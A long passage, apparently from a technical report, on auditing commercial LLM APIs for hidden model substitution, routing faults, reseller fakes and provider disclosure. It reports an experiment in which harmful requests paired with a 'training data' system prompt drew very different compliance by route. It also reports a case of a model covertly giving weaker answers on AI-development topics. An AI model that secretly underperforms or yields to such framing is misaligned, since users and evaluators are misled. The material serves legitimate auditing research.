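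The researchers also recalibrated the Hamming and rank tests on the same legitimate configurations. They made this comparison only on short answers, where both tests had zero power at a 10% share. The Hamming test used only two answers per prompt from each side, but it still had no power in a separate trial on Qwen with ten, even at a 25% share. A threshold high enough to accept every legitimate configuration presumably accepts these mixtures too. Without temperature alignment, the new method had the same problem, and its power fell to zero in three of the four settings.

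The third row of the table is the most worrying for an auditor. At a 10% share of long answers, the audit had a power of 0.69 against the previous release on a third-party host, but almost none against the same release on the developer's own platform. But on short answers with fixed settings, it detected the developer's version slightly more often than the third party's. The developer's default settings may produce cautious text with few surprising tokens for the tail count to include.

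### From detecting a second source to counting sources

Both methods are better at detecting a second source than at counting sources. *API-TAIL* reduces the whole batch to one number, which would be about the same whether one substitute answered 10% of requests or two equally untypical ones answered 5% each. IRIS has the same limitation when it only counts tells, and its estimates for separate substitutes depend on having the right models in its library.

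Separating out the tells gives the auditor a much purer sample of the substitute's output than the full set of answers. In the example with 23 tells in 100 answers, the substitute would have written about 19.5 of them and the advertised model about 3.5. But the tells are still single answers, and without a reliable list of candidates, the auditor can't determine whether one substitute or several wrote them.

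If routing is persistent, the auditor could use tells to choose which sessions to send more requests. Suppose a substitute handles 1% of 300 sessions, and tells make up half of its answers and 5% of honest ones. The auditor sends five probes to each session and follows up only where at least two answers are tells. This would select about 81% of the substitute's sessions and 2% of the honest ones, or roughly nine sessions in all. Collecting another 40 answers from each of these would bring the total to about 1,900, compared with 12,000 for collecting 40 from every session. The auditor could then cluster the selected sessions to see whether the unusual ones come from one substitute or more.

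## What audits of deployed services have found

Audits have often found endpoints that differ from a reference or from their own past behavior. They have found much less direct evidence that several variants serve one endpoint at the same time, largely because few researchers have looked for it. A comparison with a reference pools all the endpoint's answers, so it can detect the same difference whether one substitute model produced them all or three did. The clearest evidence of simultaneous variants comes from cases where someone could already group the requests by host or route.

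### Changes over time

Chauvin and colleagues tried their log-probability method on 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025, sending each a one-letter prompt every hour. The survey ran for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

The alarm rule was cautious. It compared each day's 24 readings with the next day's and required the log-probabilities to move by more than 1 on average, which means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift also had to exceed the endpoint's recent average by 12 standard deviations. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but this rule would miss changes that small, so there were probably more than 37 changes.

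Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the weights. The number is high partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which I take to be the closed ones, made up about a quarter of the observation time and had three changes. They still changed less often, about 0.3 times per endpoint per year compared with 1.1 for the rest. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes.

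Outsiders can't check what changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause. At the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Two other changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

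None of the 37 alarms shows that two variants were answering at once, and a constant split between two variants would not raise an alarm. The rule also allows large fluctuations on endpoints that have always had them, although a mixture of variants could cause them. Clustering the individual replies by their log-probabilities might still make it possible to count the variants.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a smaller survey that used only text. The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days around January 2026 and found lasting changes on eight. A change counted as lasting if it followed at least four days of answers close to the baseline and persisted for at least four more. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability survey, but eight is a small sample and the two surveys covered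 different endpoints.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. Together AI's changelog records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more of the changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar switch, since Together had redirected its own endpoint for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January. In all three cases, the evidence suggests that one variant replaced another.

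### One open model at several hosts

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with a reference. Their test flagged 11 as different, according to Wang and colleagues. At its 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have flagged one or two by chance. The survey showed that hosts of the same open model can differ noticeably, but the models it covered are now old, so the share it flagged may not hold today.

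Zhang and colleagues, who developed the IRIS audit, compared hosts directly with one another, without a reference. They tested three open models on OpenRouter, fixing each request to one host and switching off fallback to others. They sent each host two prompts 80 times each, one asking for 16 random bits and the other for eight random digits. They then used a classifier to predict which of two hosts a single answer came from, and scored it by its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

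The classifier could distinguish the hosts in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was the two hosts that served Llama 3.3 70B at 16-bit precision, where the AUC was 0.53. For each pair, the researchers reported the result from the better of the two prompts, which raises the risk of false alarms. This probably matters little here, because with 80 answers from each host, chance would rarely push the AUC above about 0.6, and the lowest value among the 14 pairs was 0.67.

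Precision explains some of the differences. One host served a DeepSeek model at 4 bits, and its answers were easy to tell from those of a host that used 8 bits, with an AUC of 0.97. But the answers of two hosts that both advertised Mistral Nemo at 8 bits were completely separable, with an AUC of 1.00. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the low-level programs that run the model. I doubt that those differences would separate the answers completely. A hidden prompt, different sampling defaults or another model could also be the cause.

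If hosts that the classifier could not separate count as one variant, these results give three variants among Llama 3.3's four hosts, three among the DeepSeek model's three, and four among Mistral Nemo's four. A customer who let OpenRouter choose the host could have received a mixture of these variants. However, the researchers did not have to discover the groups, because OpenRouter's labels supplied them.

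Ordinary answers would have been of little use without labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on natural-language answers that Gao's team had collected from nine commercial providers. Even with provider labels to learn from, it named the right provider in only 9% to 13% of cases, about the same as the 11% expected from guessing.

IRIS is also designed to detect partial substitution, but in its live tests the researchers created all the partial substitution themselves. They sent some requests to one model and some to another through OpenRouter, then ran the audit on the combined answers. They did not find a commercial gateway that was mixing models in this way.

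### Three tests that disagree

Wang and colleagues compared nine open models on OpenRouter with copies they ran themselves. They applied their tool-choice test, Gao's Hamming test and the rank test to each. They also looked for hidden text by comparing each endpoint's prompt-token count with their own.

| Model | Extra prompt tokens | Hamming test | Rank test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
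| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | differs | differs | differs |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | differs | matches | matches |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 | differs | differs | matches |
| Qwen3-14B | about 1 | differs | differs | matches |
| Llama-3-8B | about 1 | differs | differs | matches |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | matches | differs | matches |
| Qwen3-8B | none | differs | differs | matches |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | differs | matches | matches |
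| Mistral-Nemo | none | differs | differs | differs |

Of the nine endpoints, the tool-choice test accepted seven, the rank test two and the Hamming test one. All three tests agreed on only two endpoints, and found a difference in both. An auditor's choice of test could therefore change the verdict from "mostly genuine" to "mostly altered".

Nobody outside the providers knows which verdict is right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text-based tests reacted to hidden prompts, which fits the false alarms in their controlled experiments. Hidden prompts don't explain every result in the table, because three endpoints with no extra tokens also failed the Hamming test. But added text is common. In a separate scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% reported token counts that did not match the model's official prompt template.

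A match on tool choice does not rule out substitution, because the test can miss a substitute that answers many of the requests. Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o with answers from the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The test detected the mixture when the genuine model answered 40% of requests, but not when it answered 50%. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it missed the mixture even at 40%. Any of the seven accepted endpoints could therefore have sent a large minority of requests to another model without failing the test. The same limitation applies to the finding that nine OpenAI models reached through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own endpoints.

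### Unofficial resellers

The most serious mismatches come from services that sell access to closed models without the developer's permission, often in countries that the developer does not serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. They identified 17, whose addresses appeared in the code or text of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three popular services.

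Their main test was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the nearest model was not the advertised one. Three others had the right nearest model but were unusually far from the official version. The 11 mismatches differ a good deal in how suspicious they look:

| Advertised model | Nearest known model | Endpoints |
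|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Only four of the mismatches point to another company's model. In the last two rows, the apparent substitute is larger than the advertised model, which a seller would have little reason to supply, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models. The study also measured LLMmap's errors on six endpoints built for the purpose, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest samples and missed 5% of the substitutions. Those rates are far too low to explain 11 failures, but the test covered only three advertised models and neither of the model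 pairs in the last two rows.

The GPT-5 result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The two endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3% of the same problems when the researchers ran it, so a small model is very unlikely to have produced the resellers' answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that a substitute can score close to the advertised model on standard benchmarks, but I think two other explanations are more likely. LLMmap may have given the nearest label on its list to a model that isn't on the list, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models. The second explanation would mean that several variants were in use at once, which the study does not test for.

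Repeating the LLMmap questions and the mathematics problems in the same sessions would help. If some sessions resembled GLM-4-9B and failed at mathematics while others did neither, the reseller was probably splitting its traffic. If every session resembled GLM-4-9B and still solved the problems, routing by prompt or a mistaken label would be more likely.

One source may also have supplied several resellers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test, but their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official endpoint. Each version agreed with the official answers on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. The researchers conjecture that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The nearly identical agreement rates would also fit a shared supplier, though three separate suppliers using similar settings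 could produce them too.

Response times give weak evidence of switching between models. The researchers compared the standard deviation of response times at each of the 24 reseller endpoints with that of the official endpoint on two benchmarks. In 17 of the 48 comparisons, the reseller's standard deviation was more than twice as large. Switching could cause this, but so could queues, retries or the extra stop on the way to the developer's servers.

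### Switching within a conversation

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten commercial gateways, provides evidence that relates more directly to several variants at once. It reports silent model substitutions, lost conversation history, departures from published prices and unstable response times. The researchers detected substitutions by training classifiers on structured answers from known models, so this part of the study shows mismatches with a reference.

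The study also includes a 25-turn conversation, with two measurements that could reveal a switch between models partway through. Some APIs return a "system fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the model or its configuration does, and Lin and colleagues count the different codes in the conversation. They also record how much of the earlier text the server found in its cache, because a sudden drop can mean that the next request reached a different model.

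Both measurements provide groups without clustering, which makes them attractive for counting. Two fingerprints that alternate throughout a conversation would be good evidence that two configurations are running at the same time, while a single change could be an update. Neither measurement is conclusive, because a second server running the same model can also have an empty cache, and a gateway can remove or rewrite the fingerprint before passing on the reply.

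### Two routes to one Gemini model

In June 2026 an independent researcher tested whether a safety result obtained for Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through one API would hold through another. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests, taken from a public collection, to Google's own API and to OpenRouter at the same time, under the same model name. Both sets of requests used a temperature of 1 and a system prompt that told the model to be as helpful as possible and labelled the conversation as training data.

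Eleven language models from different companies graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. All 11 graders put OpenRouter higher. A simpler measure checked for a tag that the model had to add when it complied, and gave 57% and 6%. The 6% is too low because most of Google's answers were ordinary prose without the tag. On this measure, the OpenRouter version complied with every request that Google's did, plus 51 others.

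Sampling does not explain the gap. When the researcher repeated the test three days later, all 100 OpenRouter answers were different and 36 decisions changed, but the overall rate was again 57%. Sending the requests twice through OpenRouter also gave the same overall rate both times, with nine decisions differing in each direction. Google's optional content filters do not explain the gap either, since turning them off on Google's API left the rate unchanged. Nearly all the difference came from moderately harmful requests, such as those about hacking or fraud. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, OpenRouter's version complied with two and Google's with one.

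OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, which it labelled Vertex and AI Studio after two Google services. On 23 June, the researcher sent requests through only one route at a time. The Vertex route complied with about 27% of requests by the tag measure, and the AI Studio route with about 2%. Both returned the same version string, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. In a further check of 20 prompts, each repeated five times, the Vertex route's compliance rate was at least as high as the AI Studio route's on every prompt.

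The stated reasons for refusal also differed by route. On Google's own API, 73% of refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the researcher's prompt, compared with about 11% on the AI Studio route and none on the Vertex route. A hidden system prompt might have supplied the rule, or the model might have learned it in training. Either way, the phrase would be a useful feature for clustering.

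An auditor without the labels could probably have separated the two routes. Suppose each session stays on one route and contains 20 of these requests chosen at random. If the auditor assigned every session with at least two compliant answers to the more compliant variant, then at compliance rates of 27% for Vertex and 2% for AI Studio, about 2% of the Vertex sessions and 6% of the AI Studio sessions would be misclassified. Such a large difference is rare in this literature, but finding it required harmful prompts, and requests for random numbers might not have revealed it.

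The behaviour also changed over time. In five runs over twelve days, all through OpenRouter and all with the same dated version string, the compliance rate was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. A change in routing shares could account for part of the fall. If the final run sent 68% of requests to the Vertex route and the rest to AI Studio, the rates measured on 23 June (27% for Vertex and 2% for AI Studio) would give 19%. But no mixture of those rates can give 57%, so either at least one route changed or there was another route that the researcher did not isolate.

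The label on the conversation also affected compliance. In a later experiment with 1,200 calls, telling the model that the conversation was private lowered compliance on the Vertex route from 24% to 4%. The routes still differed when the label was the same, but the size of the difference depends on the prompt.

The researcher cautions that the test shows a large gap can exist but not how common such gaps are, because it covered one model name, one gateway and 100 prompts, and most runs took a single answer to each prompt. The names of the two routes are OpenRouter's own, and nobody has confirmed that they lead to the Google services they mention. OpenRouter might also alter the requests before forwarding them. The cause could be different weights, a hidden instruction or some other setting, though the researcher thinks an instruction or policy layer is more likely than two checkpoints. A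 human check of the grading covered only 32 answers, all read by the researcher. Even with these limits, the test is the best example here of two variants available at the same time under one name and one version string.

### Anthropic's routing faults

Providers rarely reveal what was behind an endpoint at a particular time, but Anthropic did so in a September 2025 postmortem, after weeks of complaints about Claude. From 5 August, its router had sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites the case as an example of a harmful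 change that went undetected for weeks.

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some customers therefore had a much worse experience than average, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period.

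Anthropic gave several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its usual evaluations were noisy and did not show the problem users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. When complaints increased on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

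The known routing share in this case allows a rough check on the clustering procedure. Suppose new sessions were misrouted at the same rate as requests. In the worst hour, an auditor would have needed 18 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted session, and 38 for the same chance of including at least three. In early August, the auditor would have needed about 370 and nearly 800, respectively.

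Because the routing was sticky, the auditor would have needed a new session for each group, but could have collected many answers within it. At 40 answers per session, an auditor could easily send the 1,520 requests for 38 sessions in an hour. Spreading them over the whole month would have been a mistake, because misrouted sessions would have made up a much smaller part of the sample.

It is much less clear whether the answers would have formed two clusters. Anthropic did not publish how the output distributions of the two kinds of server differed. With a probe as revealing as the coin flip at 65% and 35% heads, the auditor could have sorted nearly all the sessions using 40 answers from each. If the figures were 55% and 50%, the auditor would have needed about 1,100 answers per session to sort 95% of the sessions, or over 40,000 answers in the hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the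 difference, which suggests that it was not obvious, but they measured answer quality, and a good probe might have been more sensitive.

One of the overlapping faults would have been far easier to find because it occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A correctly working server would almost never do that, so one such answer would have been strong evidence of a fault, even without grouping or clustering outputs.

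Under the strict definition, Sonnet 4 probably had more than two variants on 31 August, because Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware and the other faults affected only some of the servers. Even a perfect clustering could therefore have produced several clusters, one with about 16% of the sessions, and the auditor would still have had to work out which differences mattered to customers.

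## What a cluster count proves about a provider

In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, an auditor might have found a cluster containing about 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 sessions. Customers could easily have taken that as proof that the company was secretly saving money. To justify the accusation, the auditor would have had to establish five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

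| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can output statistics supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs form clusters | A comparison with data from a single source | Yes |
| The clusters come from different served systems | Grouped answers, with checks for caching, load and drift | Usually |
| The systems have different weights | Features that respond to the model and ignore its settings, or records of the weights | Partly |
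| The provider did not disclose the difference | Documentation, notices and contracts from the same period | No |
| The provider acted deliberately | Internal records, testimony or an admission | No |

If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

### From clusters to intent

Clusters can have harmless causes that are easy to overlook. OpenAI warns customers that API requests may take longer while an automated safety check runs. An auditor who clustered answers by response time could therefore find a fast cluster and a slow one even if the same model wrote every answer. Served systems can also differ while sharing the same weights, much as one manufacturer made three kinds of amphetamine tablet by pressing them with different punches.

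Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how hard the last three claims can be to prove. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had made the model give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor sampling ordinary traffic would need about 10,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one, although questions about training infrastructure would have triggered the restriction much sooner.

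Even a clear cluster of weak answers would not have shown whether the weights differed. The original system card, Anthropic's document describing a model's safety testing, listed three possible methods of weakening answers: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activity as it runs), and fine-tuning a small set of parameters (quoted in Willison, 2026). All three could produce similar answers, but only fine-tuning changes the weights.

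Anthropic described the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card but did not notify users who received a weakened answer. After a day of criticism, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The revised card describes a fallback to an Opus model instead.

The restriction was deliberate, whereas Anthropic described the 2025 misrouting as a fault. An auditor would have seen a small share of unusual answers in both cases, so the evidence about intent comes from the company's own statements. An admission deserves more weight than a denial, because a company has little reason to admit falsely to weakening its product but an obvious reason to call a deliberate substitution an accident. Anthropic's detailed account of the misrouting makes a fault plausible, but an auditor could not confirm it from output statistics.

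### How strong the evidence is

Forensic examiners report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. They are not supposed to state the probability that a suspect is guilty. The court combines the ratio with the other evidence.

*Forensic comparison of fired cartridge cases* (Basu, Bolton-King and Morrison, 2022) calculates likelihood ratios for the metal cases that pistols eject. In one scenario, which resembles counting model variants, investigators have cartridge cases from a crime scene but no gun, and the court may need to know how many guns were fired.

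Basu and colleagues argue that a similarity score is not enough because it doesn't account for how common the shared features are. Suppose two groups of answers both favour 42 when the auditor asks for a random number, and that every model either always has this habit or never does. If half of all candidate models have it, two groups from one model will share it half the time, and two groups from different models will share it a quarter of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. If one model in 50 had the habit, the ratio would be 50.

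An auditor therefore needs to know how the plausible alternatives behave. For pistols, Basu and colleagues measured variation within and between guns, using ten cartridge cases from each of about 300 guns of the same class.

A test that flags suspicious endpoints also has a likelihood ratio, which is its power divided by its false-alarm rate. If these are 0.70 and 0.07, a flag is 10 times as probable from an endpoint that substitutes another model as from an honest one.

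Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute. Among 1,000 endpoints, the test would flag 35 of the 50 that substitute and about 67 of the 950 that do not. About 66% of the flagged endpoints would therefore be honest. An auditor who took the test's 7% false-alarm rate as the chance that a flagged endpoint is honest would greatly underestimate that chance.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all endpoints that substitute. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged endpoint would have about a 9% chance of substituting. At 30%, the chance would be 81%. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably higher among unofficial resellers than among developers' own endpoints. A flag with the same likelihood ratio would therefore justify more suspicion of a reseller than of a developer.

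The ratio's reliability also depends on the trials used to estimate it. If the method raised no false alarms on 100 honest endpoints, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. A cautious auditor would therefore divide 0.70 by 0.03 and report a ratio of about 23, rather than divide by zero and treat the evidence as infinitely strong.

Clustering may give strong evidence that a provider serves two different systems but only weak evidence that those systems use different weights. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Hamming test reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials where only the system prompt had changed. Even if the test always detected a real change of model, a positive result would be only 1.5 times as likely when the weights differ as when only the prompt differs.

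The tool-choice test separated all 630 pairs of different models and reacted to the prompt in one of 15 trials, so the ratio between the two rates is about 15. With so few trials, the true ratio could be as low as 3. It would probably be lower for a lightly fine-tuned copy of the same model, which might choose the same tools as the original.

### Testing many endpoints many times

A large survey of honest endpoints will usually produce some false alarms, and so will repeated tests of a single endpoint. If an auditor used a test with a 7% false-alarm rate on an honest endpoint every month for a year, and the false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be

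1 − 0.93¹² ≈ 58%

The test would almost certainly flag a substituting endpoint at least once too, so getting at least one flag during the year has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. At a base rate of 5%, that would raise the chance of substitution to about 8%. Auditors should report both how many tests they ran and how many raised a flag.

Two flags are much stronger evidence than one if the tests' errors are independent, because the ratio becomes 10 × 10 = 100 and the chance of substitution rises to 84%. But false alarms can have a lasting cause. Suppose 5% of honest endpoints have a harmless hidden prompt that always triggers the test, and the test flags about 2% of the others by chance. The overall false-alarm rate is still 7%, but after two flags the chance of substitution is still about 34%, the same as after one. A second test that uses a feature unaffected by hidden prompts would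 help more than repeating the first.

### What the providers disclose

To decide whether a difference was undisclosed, an auditor has to compare the count with what the provider said about the same name, period and kind of customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all document practices that can put several models behind one name.

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so an auditor who pooled answers from September to the end of November would mix at least three disclosed versions. The name "gpt-5.6" currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol. Google Cloud also redirects its auto-updated Gemini aliases to new versions.

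An alias can also point to different models for different customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers approved to use its cybersecurity models that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their approved access. Two accounts that get different answers may therefore have different permissions, so an auditor should check those permissions before reporting a hidden variant.

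Other names are meant to stay fixed, but without a date they can look like moving aliases. Anthropic's fixed model IDs have had no date since Claude 4.6. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind them, and tells customers that an unexpected change in behaviour most likely comes from an infrastructure update. OpenAI's model page for GPT-5.6 Cyber describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, and the only snapshot it lists has no date in its name.

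A service can change while its model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models processed images but kept their names. An auditor who sent only text might have found no difference, even though customers who used images could have noticed a large one.

Fallbacks depend on the product as well as the prompt. In Claude's apps, Anthropic by default switches models automatically, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that produced it. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for certain biology and AI-development requests, and may fall back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Three models can therefore answer conversations that began with Opus 5.5. A file or search result can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

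API customers have to request fallbacks themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request otherwise returns a refusal. With fallbacks on, the response names the model that answered and lists each attempt. For about an hour after a fallback, requests in the same conversation that allow fallbacks can go straight to the fallback model. An auditor who treated those requests as independent would overestimate how often the original model declines. Customers can't look up every routing rule in advance because the Models API doesn't provide the default ones.

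Two clusters in answers about software exploits would therefore be unremarkable in a Claude app. They would contradict Anthropic's documentation if they came from an API account with fallbacks off and other evidence showed that the weights differed. Differences in wording alone would not contradict it, because the company allows for changes to the infrastructure around the model.

OpenAI has also switched models in response to sensitive requests, and it has not always told users at the time of the switch. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company was testing a system that temporarily moved emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints from paying users who wanted to stay with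 the model they had chosen.

Something similar happened with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted an OpenAI statement that it was rerouting some users after cybersecurity checks and planned to add notifications. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April 2026, users saw a notice when the system sent a flagged request to the less capable GPT-5.2. An auditor who found two clusters before the notices were added would have detected rerouting that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged but did not tell users about when it happened.

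Identifiers in the response can help. OpenAI can return a system fingerprint and the service tier that processed the request, and Anthropic returns a model name. Neither provider's identifiers fully describe the served system. In the two-route Gemini test, both routes returned the same version string even though they behaved very differently.

### Consequences for safety evaluations

A safety evaluation applies only to the variant that answered its questions, even if another variant has the same name. The two Gemini routes complied with about 2% and 27% of the same harmful requests, so an evaluator who reached only the safer route would have badly underestimated the risk to customers on the other.

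Mixing the variants doesn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and sees no harmful behaviour. With 95% confidence, the overall rate is at most about 1%. But if one variant answered only 30 of those tests, its own rate could be as high as 10%. To support the 1% limit for every variant, the evaluator needs about 300 tests of each one.

Fallbacks also complicate capability tests. Suppose a model would solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, its fallback would solve 40%, and safety classifiers block the first model on a randomly chosen 30% of tasks. With fallbacks on, the score is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. With fallbacks off and each refusal scored as zero, the score is 0.7 × 80% = 56%. These scores measure two ways of deploying the model with safeguards, and both are below the 80% it could solve without them.

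The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built this distinction into Inspect, its evaluation software. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in each test. Evaluators can also make a test fail with an error when the model refuses, because a refusal would otherwise usually score zero and look like an ordinary failure. These records are useful for disclosed fallbacks, but they rely on what the provider returns.

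Evaluators sometimes apply the results for one model name to another because both have the same weights. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to be about as aligned as Claude Mythos 5, since both names refer to the same underlying model. Shared weights are reasonable evidence, but a safeguard that steers the model's internal activity or adds fine-tuned parameters could change the behaviour that the evaluation measured. The original system card had a footnote about the alignment of models with Fable's hidden safeguards, and Anthropic removed the footnote when it replaced those safeguards.

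Evaluation reports should therefore give the route, date, settings and any returned identifiers along with the model name. Evaluators also need to repeat tests after significant changes. When OpenAI fixed the image bug, it advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations even though the model names had not changed.

### Signed records, trusted hardware and logs

A provider that recognises probes can answer them differently from ordinary requests, so even a perfect count of the variants behind the probe answers might not describe what customers receive. The service's own records could provide evidence that no clustering method can.

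The simplest option is for the provider to attach a signed record to every response, listing the model version, precision, hidden prompt, filters, sampling settings and route. To keep the prompt secret, the provider could list only its hash, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does. An auditor could then count configurations by counting distinct records, without clustering outputs. The auditor would still have to decide which differences matter, since fixing a typo in the hidden prompt would change the hash.

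A signature would stop a gateway from altering the developer's record unnoticed, but it would not prove the record was true. A dishonest provider could sign a statement that names the expensive model while serving the cheap one. The record would still be useful evidence in a dispute, because the provider could not deny having made the claim.

Trusted hardware lets customers rely less on the provider's claims about what it is running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the software inside it, even from the machine's operator. The hardware computes a hash of that software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. If the hash also covers the model's weights, a customer can check what is running by comparing the hash with the expected value.

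Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, total output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The loss at high traffic is small enough to be practical, but the test did not cover a large model spread over many processors. Cai and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs of correct computation, which do not rely on special hardware but are still far too slow for large models.

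Trusted hardware also has gaps. Customers must trust its manufacturer, and someone has to publish reliable hashes of the weights and software. For a secret model, a matching hash can show that the same file is running as before, but customers need other evidence that it is the advertised model. The hash also doesn't cover any hidden prompt, filter or router outside the protected environment. Unless each answer is tied to that environment, a provider could show customers a genuine system and send their requests elsewhere.

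Routing logs would give the most direct view of past traffic. Investigators could use them to calculate each system's share of real requests and find out when that share changed and which customers the change affected. Anthropic's own investigation produced such figures for the 2025 fault. Logs can also help establish intent if investigators can read the routing rules and the internal discussions behind them. A written instruction to send free users to a cheaper model would be much stronger evidence of intent than any pattern in the answers.

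Investigators need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to get its logs, and the provider may have deleted or altered them. Privacy rules may also prevent investigators from reading the conversations. Even an unaltered log may record only which server received a request, and an engineer could have loaded the wrong weights on that server by mistake.

A cluster count can help check a provider's records. If the logs show one configuration but carefully grouped answers form two clusters, investigators can rerun the same probes on each server and look for one that behaves differently.
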